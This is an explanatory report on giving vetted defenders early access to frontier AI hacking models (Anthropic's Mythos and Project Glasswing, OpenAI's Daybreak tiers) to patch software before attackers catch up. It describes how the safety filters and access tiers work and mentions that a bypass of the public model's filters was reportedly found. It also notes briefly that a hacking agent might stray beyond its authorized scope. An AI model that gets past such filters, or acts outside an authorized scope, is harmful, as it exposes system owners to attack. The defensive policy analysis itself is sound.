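# Giving defenders early access to frontier AI to fix software before attackers have matching models

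## What is the proposal, and where did it come from?

Early access for defenders is a cybersecurity policy proposal under which a company that builds an AI model unusually good at breaking into software lets vetted defenders use it first, so that they can fix the software before attackers have a model as capable. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried this on a large scale. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find flaws in widely used programs and write working attacks on them. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to selected defenders under the name Project Glasswing. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that roughly 50 organizations had access, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services.

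Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said the work was urgent because, at the current rate of progress, such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely.

### From a flaw to an attack, or to a repair

All large programs contain mistakes, and most of them never hurt anyone. A mistake is a vulnerability if it lets someone make the software do something its owner does not allow. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to attack a system.

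A coding mistake can exist for years before it becomes a vulnerability, and even then it may be hard to exploit. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account of the model, describe such a flaw in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. FFmpeg divides a video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to, using the number 65,535 to mean "not yet assigned". Ordinary video never comes near that many slices, but an attacker can build a frame that does. The program then treats empty space as a neighbouring slice, writes to memory it should not touch and crashes. The mistake dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganized the code. Carlini and colleagues think it would still be hard to turn into a working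 exploit, since it lets an attacker write only a few stray bytes.

An attacker needs both a flaw and a working exploit for it, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out. AI models became good at finding flaws before they became good at exploiting them. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was decent at the first and very poor at the second. Starting from vulnerabilities it had found in Firefox, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic reran the test with Mythos Preview, the model produced a working exploit 181 times.

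Outsiders also saw a jump. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, mostly of exploit-writing, into one index. It put the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the 90% interval is 3 to 13 months, so the exact figure deserves little weight. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported significant improvement on multi-step attacks. The institute runs these attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that show how far a human or AI attacker can get. Epoch AI notes that on one range, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all ten.

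Epoch AI found the picture less clear for discovering flaws, because earlier models were already good at it and Project Glasswing brought a surge of spending on the search. A model that is good at writing exploits does seem to help defenders confirm that a flaw is real, since they can check whether the model can break in through it. This keeps them from wasting time on false alarms.

An attacker who discovers a vulnerability first has a zero-day, a flaw that is unknown to the software's maker and has no fix. If a defender discovers it first, several steps remain before users are protected. The first is triage, which means checking the reported flaws, discarding false or duplicate ones, and ranking the rest by urgency. Next comes coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes only after a fix or a deadline. (Carlini and colleagues set theirs at 90 plus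 45 days after the report.) The maker then writes and tests a fix, perhaps with the help of automated repair, software that does both and now usually runs on AI models. Finally, users have to install the fix.

Attackers get another chance at this last step, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can work out where the flaw was. The time between a fix becoming visible to outsiders and users installing it is called the patch gap. During this gap, an unpatched machine may be an easier target than it was before the fix came out. Security researchers call a flaw in this state an N-day, and Mythos Preview can write exploits for N-days too. Defenders can also harden their systems, which means making them more difficult to attack in advance by fixing flaws or changing the design.

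Attack and defence draw on the same skill. Anthropic did not set out to train a model for hacking. According to Carlini and colleagues, the model's abilities came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and the same improvements that made it better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them. A developer therefore cannot easily release only the defensive abilities, but it can choose who gets the model and when.

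### How the idea developed

An older version of the idea concerned which technologies to build, not who should get them first. Its best-known name, "d/acc" or defensive acceleration, comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) proposed it as an alternative both to slowing technology down and to speeding all of it up. He argued that some technologies make defence easier and others make attack easier, and that people should deliberately push the defensive ones. He credits the core of this to differential technology development, an earlier principle from the effective altruist literature. Computer security is one of the fields the essay covers, with examples such as security chips in phones, browsers that restrict what an application can reach, and hardened operating systems, all of which anyone can use without being vetted.

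The "d" in d/acc also stood for decentralization and democracy. Buterin complained of too many plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power", and in a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), called for protection that works without assuming the good guys are in charge. Early access rests on a similar assumption, since a company chooses which defenders to trust. Its supporters have kept d/acc's focus on defense but set decentralization aside, at least for a while.

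The follow-up also contains an argument they could use. Discussing an emergency cut in the world's computing power, Buterin wrote that a year of "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. By this reasoning, extra time can be very valuable if somebody uses it to work with that urgency.

Other researchers started from the assumption that dangerous capabilities will spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) urged more attention to adaptation, to complement controls on what AI systems can do. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, which summarizes the same framework, lists three points at which society can step in: avoiding the harmful use, defending against the first harm, and remedying what follows. For a cyberattack on a hospital, that might mean prosecuting hackers, patching the software (the step early access is meant to help with), and keeping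 good backups.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, named the time available for such work the "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she defines it as the gap between frontier models, the most capable in existence, and the models that everyone can get. She argues that training the most capable model gets more expensive every year, while reaching any fixed level of ability, such as the level needed to hack a power grid, gets dramatically cheaper. A capability that needs a world-class computing cluster today may need only a high-end gaming chip in a couple of years. A government that wanted to stop this spread indefinitely would have to police a growing number of people, with diminishing effect.

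Toner expects the buffer to end, so she recommends extending it and making use of it. Developers can extend it by delaying wide release, and forecasters can make it start earlier by predicting a capability sooner. Much of the work she suggests for this period doesn't require AI, such as teaching infrastructure operators about the threats they will soon face. She acknowledges that this might not be enough, since someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

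The head start in an early-access scheme is shorter than Toner's buffer. It runs from the day vetted defenders get an AI system to the day attackers get a matching one, meaning a system from any source that is about as good at finding and exploiting flaws. The buffer lasts until that capability is widespread, but a single well-funded attacker can end the head start long before then by getting a matching system.

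The proposal took its present shape in a May 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) recall coining the term "differential access" in that report for a strategy of shaping access to AI cyber capabilities to favour defence. The report described a sliding scale on which developers would promote low-risk capabilities to everyone, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous to all but a few, favouring defenders at every point. It also argued against withholding dangerous models entirely, because adversaries can use open models just behind the frontier, steal better ones or build their own, and defenders with nothing comparable would be worse off than before.

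One of its schemes was a "rapid response force of keystone defenders", in which small, trusted coalitions of AI developers and makers of software that others depend on would use the models to find and fix flaws in their own code. The report's examples included Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which were Project Glasswing partners eleven months later. Ee and Kraprayoon point out the overlap without claiming that Anthropic took the plan from them. They also concede that managed access delays the benefits of new models, makes a developer's claims hard for outsiders to check, and divides organizations into those with access and those without, which is partly why they now want a government-backed effort to reach hospitals and utilities.

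OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, adopted similar language later in 2026. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes a narrowing "defender's window" and mentions a joint call by OpenAI and more than 150 organizations to use that window.

### The argument in five premises

The case for early access depends on five assumptions being at least roughly true. Most can be partly true, so a head start half as long as supporters hoped for might still let defenders fix some important flaws.

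1. The frontier developer gets the capability first. At the moment of invention this is trivially true, and the dispute is over how long it stays true. A competitor may be weeks behind and less careful. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and which nobody can recall. Others may use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities, or a thief may take the original. How soon do openly available models catch up? Can theft, leaks or copying end the head start sooner? And does the least cautious developer set its length for everyone?

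2. Defenders can use the capability before attackers do. This takes an early-access program, a developer's scheme for giving vetted defenders a model, or fewer restrictions on it, before or instead of the general public. If the public gets a version too, it also takes safeguards: refusal training (teaching the model to decline harmful requests), filters, monitoring and account bans. The R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* objects that tiered access fails to keep capable models from attackers and succeeds in keeping them from defenders whom nobody selected. Hence two practical questions: which programs exist and how they work, and whom they leave unprotected.

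3. Defenders find the flaws that attackers would find. Finding a great many flaws is not enough. If a program has a thousand and its makers repair nine hundred, an attacker can choose among the other hundred. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from a Washington think tank, adds a worry about money. As the best models get more expensive to run, defenders may be unable to afford a search of everything they own, while an attacker pays to search one promising corner. On the other hand, two parties running similar models over the same code may well turn up the same flaws, which would help the defenders. The evidence to look for is what defenders have actually found with early access.

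4. Fixes reach machines in time. Triage, disclosure, repair and installation all use up the head start, and hurrying has its own dangers. Ee and Kraprayoon recall the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which disrupted airports around the world. How long a head start would have to be depends on these delays, and so on whether repair can keep up with discovery and whether fixes reach users before attackers can use them.

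5. The gain lasts. Carlini and colleagues compare AI models with fuzzers, tools that feed a program masses of random input to see what breaks. People feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but today they are a standard part of defence. Anthropic's researchers expect the same here "eventually", after a transition that "may be tumultuous". The analogy is encouraging but loose, because the next model may find flaws that this one missed, and programmers keep writing new code. Toner considers the reply that defenders can always hold a newer model than attackers do, and thinks it works to some extent in some cases. What happened once attackers could use comparable models, and can a short head start give lasting protection?

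### The rival views

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang are among those who would restrict access. As Toner sums up their position, they want to keep dangerous models from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards. Others would release models broadly with safeguards. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) takes this view, arguing that strong cyber capabilities should reach defenders of every kind, with more access for users who have earned more trust. A third group would release models openly. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues for this approach on the grounds that a community able to inspect and repair its own tools is safer than one that depends on a single vendor.

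## How long would a head start have to be?

A head start has to last long enough for defenders to find flaws, fix them, and get the fixes onto people's machines. The time needed varies by software, but a simple model shows what it depends on and which kinds of effort would shorten it.

### Three shares and a date

Suppose defenders want to reduce "exposure", meaning every flaw that attackers could find, counted once for each machine that has it. A piece of exposure disappears only when defenders find the flaw, the software's maker fixes it, and the machine's owner installs the fix. So the total reduction is a product of three shares:

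exposure removed = share of attackers' flaws that defenders find × share of those that makers fix × share of machines that get the fix

Suppose attackers could find 1,000 flaws, defenders find 80% of them, software makers fix 60% of those defenders find, and owners install the fixes on 70% of machines. Together, these steps remove 33.6% of the exposure (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7). The remaining exposure is equal to that from 664 completely unfixed flaws, or 664 "flaw-equivalents".

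If defenders then improve the search enough to find 95% of the flaws, about 601 flaw-equivalents remain. If they leave the search at 80% but raise fixing to 90% and installation to 85%, about 388 remain. Even a perfect search would leave 580. The share of flaws eliminated can never exceed the success rate of the weakest stage, so money spent on a stage that already works well is mostly wasted.

All three shares grow with time, so the length of the head start determines how large they are when it ends. The table adds dates to the example, again using invented numbers.

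| Head start | Found | Fixed | Installed | Exposure removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 70% | 30% | 40% | 8% |
| 6 months | 80% | 60% | 70% | 34% |
| 12 months | 90% | 90% | 85% | 69% |

In this example, the second three months of a head start remove three times as much exposure as the first three, because most of the flaws are still waiting for a fix early on. Under Anthropic's disclosure deadline of 90 plus 45 days, a software maker that used all the time allowed would publish a fix four and a half months after hearing of the flaw, and installation would only start then.

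There is no specific date at which the head start becomes long enough. Defenders keep working after it ends, though attackers are then searching too. The model slightly overstates how well defenders would do because it leaves out the extra danger during the patch gap.

### Would attackers have found the same flaws?

The first share covers only flaws that attackers would find, because fixing any other flaw doesn't stop an attack. Attackers ignore most flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reported that the security firm VulnCheck could confirm attacks on only 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI help, about the same rate as for other vulnerabilities.

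Hunting for flaws may be nearly pointless if attackers are unlikely to rediscover the particular flaws that defenders find, since removing those flaws would hardly reduce the number attackers can use. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, trace this argument to the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who made it in 2005.

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often separate parties find the same flaw. They were part of a separate debate over whether governments should keep zero-days secret for spying or report them to the software's makers. Frequent rediscovery is an argument against secrecy, and it also strengthens the case for early access.

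For the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained records of about 200 exploits that a private research group had built between 2002 and 2016, and checked which of the underlying flaws other people had since found and disclosed. The share was 5.7% of the group's stock in a typical year, under 1% in a typical 90 days, and 40% over the whole 14 years. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted less than about a year and a half. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, RAND measured how many of the flaws later became public, so these figures would miss any that a rival found and kept secret.

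Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public bug reports instead. They took 2,679 mostly serious vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted those that at least two separate parties had reported. The rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat reports came within a month of the first.

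These figures are probably too low, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out and because records were incomplete. OpenSSL's records credit one finder for Heartbleed, a notorious 2014 flaw, though two teams found it within days of each other. On the other hand, Herr and colleagues include easier flaws than the ones RAND studied, and easy flaws probably attract more finders. In figures they obtained from Bugcrowd, which runs rewards programs for bug reports, 16.9% of the most severe flaws and 28.1% of the next tier were found more than once.

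RAND's yearly figure, 5.7%, is the portion of attack-grade flaws that the rest of the world found and disclosed in a year. It is fairly close to the first share in the model, at least for a skilled attacker. If 5.7% replaces the 80% in the invented example, the defenders remove 24 flaw-equivalents out of 1,000. With Android's 21.9%, they remove 92. If nothing had changed since 2017, a year's head start would hardly be worth the effort.

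The share could rise if defenders searched thoroughly enough to find most of the existing flaws, or if both sides tended to find the same ones. AI might bring about either.

### Do AI models find the same flaws?

People who maintain widely used software increasingly think that different researchers are finding the same bugs. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, lead developer of the HAProxy networking software, as saying that reports to the Linux kernel's security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. Two different people also began reporting the same bug daily, which "never happened before". In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" and argued that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret" (TechRadar, *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*). The kernel's new documentation describes several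 researchers finding the same bugs, "often on the same day" (quoted in Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*).

Software makers also receive duplicate reports of a flaw while it is still under embargo, the agreed period of secrecy before a fix. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026) replies to a developer who had seen independent groups using AI tools send such duplicates during an embargo.

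More reports would produce more duplicates on their own, so these accounts don't prove that AI models tend to find the same bugs. Controlled tests are better evidence. *PROBE* (2026) compared bugs that AI coding agents found with bugs that human maintainers had fixed. A run of GPT-5.6 Luna was typically about six times as good at finding the bugs another run of the same agent had found as at finding the ones the maintainers had fixed.

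The agreement extended to other models. If Luna found a bug in all nine of its runs, another model had an 87% chance of finding it too. If Luna never found it, the chance was 5%. Random picks from the same categories of bug would have given 12 to 17%. (The test covers bugs in general, and most bugs are of no use to an attacker.)

*HoF-Bench* (2026) is closer to the real problem. It tested whether ten models, none of them at the frontier, could rediscover 95 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that AI had originally found. The best model found 65 in four passes. One pass each from the four leading models found about 68, which the paper presents as a benefit of using different models, but the gain is small. A rough calculation from the paper's averages suggests that four finders with independent results would have found about 80. All forty passes together found 84. However, the sample favours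 agreement between models because it includes only flaws that AI had already found.

Repeated runs agree less on less familiar flaws. For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk gave models the same code five times. Of the flaws they reported that Snyk's own scanner also flags, 85% appeared in all five runs. Of the other reports, only 14% did, and about half appeared just once. Many of these other reports may be false alarms, but if some are real, an attacker who keeps rerunning the search will eventually find flaws that the defender's runs missed.

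*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) gave seven models equal budgets to search the core of Windows for bugs. The strongest found 116 distinct bugs, while three open-weight models found between 13 and 19 each. If the strongest model found most of the same bugs as the open-weight models, a defender using it has already seen most of what attackers with those weaker models could find, but the counts alone don't show how much the findings overlap.

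Together, the tests suggest that the first share could be many times RAND's 5.7%, at least against attackers who also rely on AI. They are much weaker evidence about flaws that human experts found by hand and are keeping for later, because the agents' findings in *PROBE* overlapped so little with people's.

Overlap also creates a risk, because the flaws that defenders find most easily are the ones attackers will find first once they have a matching model. A long list of known but unfixed flaws is therefore roughly a list of what attackers are about to target. The benefit of a head start then depends on the second and third shares.

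### Why the leader's advantage exists, and why it runs out

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) offers a theory of why the head start exists. A model's performance depends on how much computing its developer can buy for a given sum, and on how well the training methods use it. Both improve every year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

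This has two effects. The price of reaching any fixed level of performance falls, as Toner described, so more people can reach it (the "access effect"). Any fixed budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders reach levels that nobody has reached before (the "performance effect"). The biggest spender therefore gets a new capability first, a mid-sized company gets it some time later, and an individual can eventually afford it, by which time the leader has something better.

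The theory also gives a rough way to estimate the delay. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given ability halves every nine months, as it did for image recognition between 2012 and 2022. Someone who can afford an eighth as much computing as the leader would have to wait for three halvings, or 27 months. Cheaper chips would shorten the wait. A growing budget would let the leader reach the next ability sooner, but it wouldn't lengthen the wait for this one.

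But this wait applies to an attacker who trains a model from scratch. Attackers can also download an open-weight model, steal one, or use one through a paid service, and Pilz and colleagues list all three as ways around the cost barrier. So the measured lag of open-weight models is a better guide to the length of the head start than the price of training.

The same paper briefly describes the early-access idea, suggesting that tools built on advanced models "could find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them". It also notes that performance on some tasks reaches a ceiling, as it did for reading handwritten digits in the early 2000s, and followers then catch up because the leader can't improve further. If finding flaws in ordinary software has a similar ceiling, defenders will lose their advantage in quality, though they might still run more copies of the model than attackers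 can afford.

### When both sides search harder

Even after attackers catch up, it matters how far the search has already gone. Garfinkel and Dafoe work this out with a small model. A system has N flaws. The attacker makes enough effort to find A of them and the defenders enough to find D, each at random. The attacker gets a zero-day whenever they find a flaw that the defenders have missed. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number is:

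zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

With 1,000 flaws and an effort of 100 on each side, the attacker gets 90 zero-days. That number peaks at 250 when each side's effort is 500, then falls to 90 at 900 and zero at 1,000. Equal improvements in both sides' tools therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, because the two sides mostly find different flaws when they search little, but increasingly find the same ones as their searches become thorough.

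With a head start, defenders might have found 800 flaws by the time an attacker arrives with an effort of 500. The attacker would then get 100 zero-days, compared with 250 in an even race. This is probably the best theoretical argument for early access, because defenders can get past the dangerous middle of the curve while attackers are still at the bottom of it.

However, the model leaves out repair, treating a flaw as harmless once a defender knows about it. With the 60% fixing rate and 70% installation rate from the earlier example, the attacker has the equivalent of 332 usable flaws on the average machine, not 100. Most of the predicted benefit is lost because many known flaws haven't been fixed or their patches haven't been installed.

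Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that programmers add no new flaws during the contest and that the flaws one side finds are unrelated to those the other finds. Defenders do worse if programmers keep adding flaws, and it is uncertain whether the supply of flaws ever runs low. Overlap between the two sides' discoveries helps defenders. If both sides find the same flaws in the same order, an attacker who is behind finds only flaws the defender has already found. In 2019 they thought automation's short-run effect was ambiguous and suggested settling the question with data on how much automated tools' discoveries overlap, which the 2026 tests have begun to provide.

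### Who pays for the search?

In that model a unit of effort costs both sides the same, but in practice the defender has far more to search. If a careful search of one program costs $2,000 (an invented price), a company that runs 500 programs would spend $1 million to check them all, while an attacker who tries five of them would spend $10,000. CNAS, which raised this concern, notes that the same economics have long favoured human hackers.

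Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) add, in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, that attackers can tolerate failure rates that would be disastrous for defenders. A criminal who wants money and doesn't care whom it comes from can run cheap automated attempts against thousands of targets and profit from a few successes.

Defenders don't each have to search all 500 programs themselves. The programs mostly come from makers with many other customers, and a fix at the source protects every customer who installs it. One search of a popular browser can therefore help its users worldwide, whereas attackers who don't share what they find have to repeat each other's work. Garfinkel and Dafoe include this in their model by treating everyone with an interest in patching as a single defender. The wide reach of each fix is also one of the better reasons to give the makers of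 common software early access before anyone else.

Prices so far support the reply. In *HoF-Bench*, twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 of the 95 vulnerabilities for $66. The cheapest model in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* cost about $11 per distinct bug. At those rates, a large software maker can easily afford to search its own code many times, though the strongest models cost more and a search that finds nothing still costs money.

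Still, an attacker needs only one open flaw, so a drop in total exposure can overstate defenders' progress. In the example of 1,000 invented flaws, with 664 flaw-equivalents left, an attacker who picks flaws at random has to try about 1.5 on average before one works on a given machine. With 388 left, it takes about 2.6. To raise that to ten, defenders would have to remove 90% of the exposure, which requires each of the three shares to reach around 97%. A head start too short for that can still make attacks less frequent and more expensive, but it won't keep a determined attacker out.

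Sharing the cost also doesn't help software with no active maker or only one customer. Zhuo and colleagues expect AI to make attacks profitable on embedded devices, niche web services and other barely maintained code, which criminals used to ignore because a custom exploit cost more than it could earn. Each owner has to pay the full cost of searching for flaws and then find someone who can write the fix. A longer head start does little for owners who can't do either.

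## Which programs give defenders early access, and how do they work?

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave defenders early access in 2026, but their programs initially worked very differently. Anthropic gave its strongest model only to a short list of organizations. OpenAI invited thousands of people to verify their identities, then relaxed its models' restrictions in stages for those who passed. Each company has since copied so much from the other that by late November the two programs had a similar structure.

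### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic named eleven launch partners. Most were large technology and security companies such as Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and CrowdStrike. The bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, also joined. Google joined too, although it builds competing models. Its cloud service is one of several through which members can use Mythos. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate scheme. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

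Anthropic expected members to search their own code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and run penetration tests, which are attacks on a system with its owner's permission. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million for each of the first 50 organizations if split equally. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organizations.

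In return, Anthropic publicly asked little of its partners beyond sharing information and good practice with each other "to the extent they're able". Anthropic also promised a public report within 90 days.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It chose them by how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each organization first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, because anyone who broke into a member's account could also use the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency,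 ENISA, also received access.

### One model under two names

In the June 2 announcement, Anthropic also wrote that no developer it knew of had safeguards good enough for a general release of a model like Mythos. A week later, it released such a model to the public, Claude Fable 5, along with Claude Mythos 5, which was at first only for Glasswing members. Anthropic said the two were the same underlying model. Filters in Fable 5 detect questions on risky topics such as cybersecurity and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the filters cautiously, so they catch some harmless requests, but they are triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards.

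The two statements can be reconciled. Letting defenders through a filter while keeping attackers out requires judging each person's intent. Fable 5's filters mostly avoid this difficulty by blocking everyone from "dual-use" security work, which can serve both attack and defence. Defenders who need to do such work have to get access to Mythos.

This split made the defenders' head start also depend on the public model's filters. In April, an attacker who wanted Mythos Preview's abilities had to steal the model or find an equally capable one. After June 9, the same model as Mythos 5 was available to the public behind filters, and an attacker who got past them would immediately have a matching capability. On June 12, a US government order led Anthropic to disable both models for all customers, including Glasswing members. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend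 access* (2026), the company understood that the government believed it had learned of a bypass method.

Anthropic also began keeping records of all traffic on Mythos-class models, including traffic from business customers, for 30 days. SecurityBrief Asia reported that Anthropic did this to catch complex attacks, such as misuse spread over many requests, and to reduce false alarms in the filters. Anthropic said it would not train new models on this data.

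By August Anthropic had added a third option, giving customers the model's results without direct access to the model. Enterprise customers could use Claude Security to have Mythos 5 scan their code. They received a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix, and a person had to approve every patch. They couldn't ask Mythos to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour happens when a user can steer the model directly. Anthropic was also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way.

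This should reach far more defenders than membership could, particularly those without a security team able to direct a model. But it relies on customers scanning only code they own. Anyone can copy an open-source program, and a list of its flaws would give an attacker much of what they need.

Alongside these changes, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund, again in credits, for organizations that help open-source projects patch flaws, automate the work, or redesign software to resist whole classes of attack.

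The two-name arrangement has continued through later versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on September 1 that Fable 5.1 was public while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. By the start of December, the restricted program also included Mythos 5.2.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI's program began on February 5, two months before Glasswing, as a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then the company's strongest model for security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from the code's owner or from someone who stole it. Since refusing all such requests would make the model useless to defenders and accepting them all would help attackers, OpenAI decided to check the person as well as the request. Teams that needed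 fewer restrictions could ask to join an invitation-only group, and the company offered $10 million in credits for defensive work.

A week after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI announced it was expanding its own program for defenders to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its public model that refuses fewer requests and can help take apart compiled software without the source code. OpenAI limited the model to the program's highest tiers, but also gave it to the British and American government institutes that test AI models.

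On April 16 OpenAI listed 17 companies that had signed up. Five of them (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also Glasswing launch partners. The best-resourced defenders could therefore use the restricted models from both programs, while many smaller ones had access to neither.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on May 7, gives an example of how responses differ by access tier. A user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. GPT-5.5 declines by default and offers a safer check, but for a verified user it writes and tests the exploit. When the user then asks for an attack on a live website, GPT-5.5 declines even for the verified user, while GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the attack and tries it on a test service.

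These versions differ mostly in what users are permitted to do with them. OpenAI said it did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. It offered the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure, and in June it gave an improved version to about 30 partners, CyberMaterial reported. The improved version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, up from 81.8%.

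Also in May, OpenAI launched a wider security initiative called Daybreak. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described it as more open than Anthropic's program "but still carefully gated". In August, OpenAI divided trusted access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives verified defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer blocks. Daybreak Red is for people who attack systems with permission, and adds the specialized Cyber models.

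OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the tiers on a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. The newest general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red users get, completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. These figures mainly measure willingness to comply with the requests. On another internal test, which asked models to find flaws and report them well, GPT-5.6-Cyber did slightly worse than the general model. OpenAI thinks this was because it sometimes wrote shorter reports.

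OpenAI released its latest specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, on November 5 with tighter limits than its predecessors. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered it to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could "supercharge cyberattacks" in the wrong hands. Even organizations that already have Daybreak Red need separate approval. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes training the model to stay within the scope that a researcher sets, because a capable hacking agent might otherwise enter systems nobody meant it to touch.

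OpenAI has also promised far more money than it did in February. Its *Daybreak* sets out $1 billion in subsidized access over six months for state and local governments, critical-infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Most of the support from both companies comes as credits for their own models, which pay for searching for vulnerabilities and drafting fixes, but a small water utility would still need someone to install those fixes.

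### What an applicant has to show

Since October 6, Anthropic has run its restricted access through the Cyber Verification Program, an older scheme it rebuilt with three tiers. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Individuals, including independent researchers and open-source maintainers, can apply with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations supply their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets a two-day target for decisions.

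Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit writing, and only organizations can apply. An in-house team must provide evidence of a working security program, such as a recognized security certification or a paid bug-reporting scheme at least a year old. The organization must also confirm that it runs background checks, controls the devices its staff use, and restricts what those devices can connect to. It may approve up to 75 users.

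The top tier, Specialized Access, is for testing systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and allows up to 25 users. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

OpenAI asks individuals for an identity check, a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that stops anyone from logging in with only a stolen password. Individuals can apply only for Blue, as OpenAI reserves Red for organizations, with occasional exceptions. It warns that buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

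Both companies forbid attacks on systems without the owner's permission. Anthropic also bars some activities in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and attacks that knock services offline. Neither company lets members give their customers access to the model. A security firm can use Claude for client work if Anthropic approves that service separately and staff review everything the client receives.

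To join, most members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, although organizations with an exemption can avoid this for internal work. OpenAI treats privacy as a separate matter, and approval for its Daybreak program doesn't include a promise not to retain data. A bank or government agency could reasonably hesitate to let either company keep its data, because its requests to the model may amount to a list of its own security weaknesses. Anthropic is preparing a system that would let such customers keep the records in cloud storage they control.

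### A short list or a wide gate?
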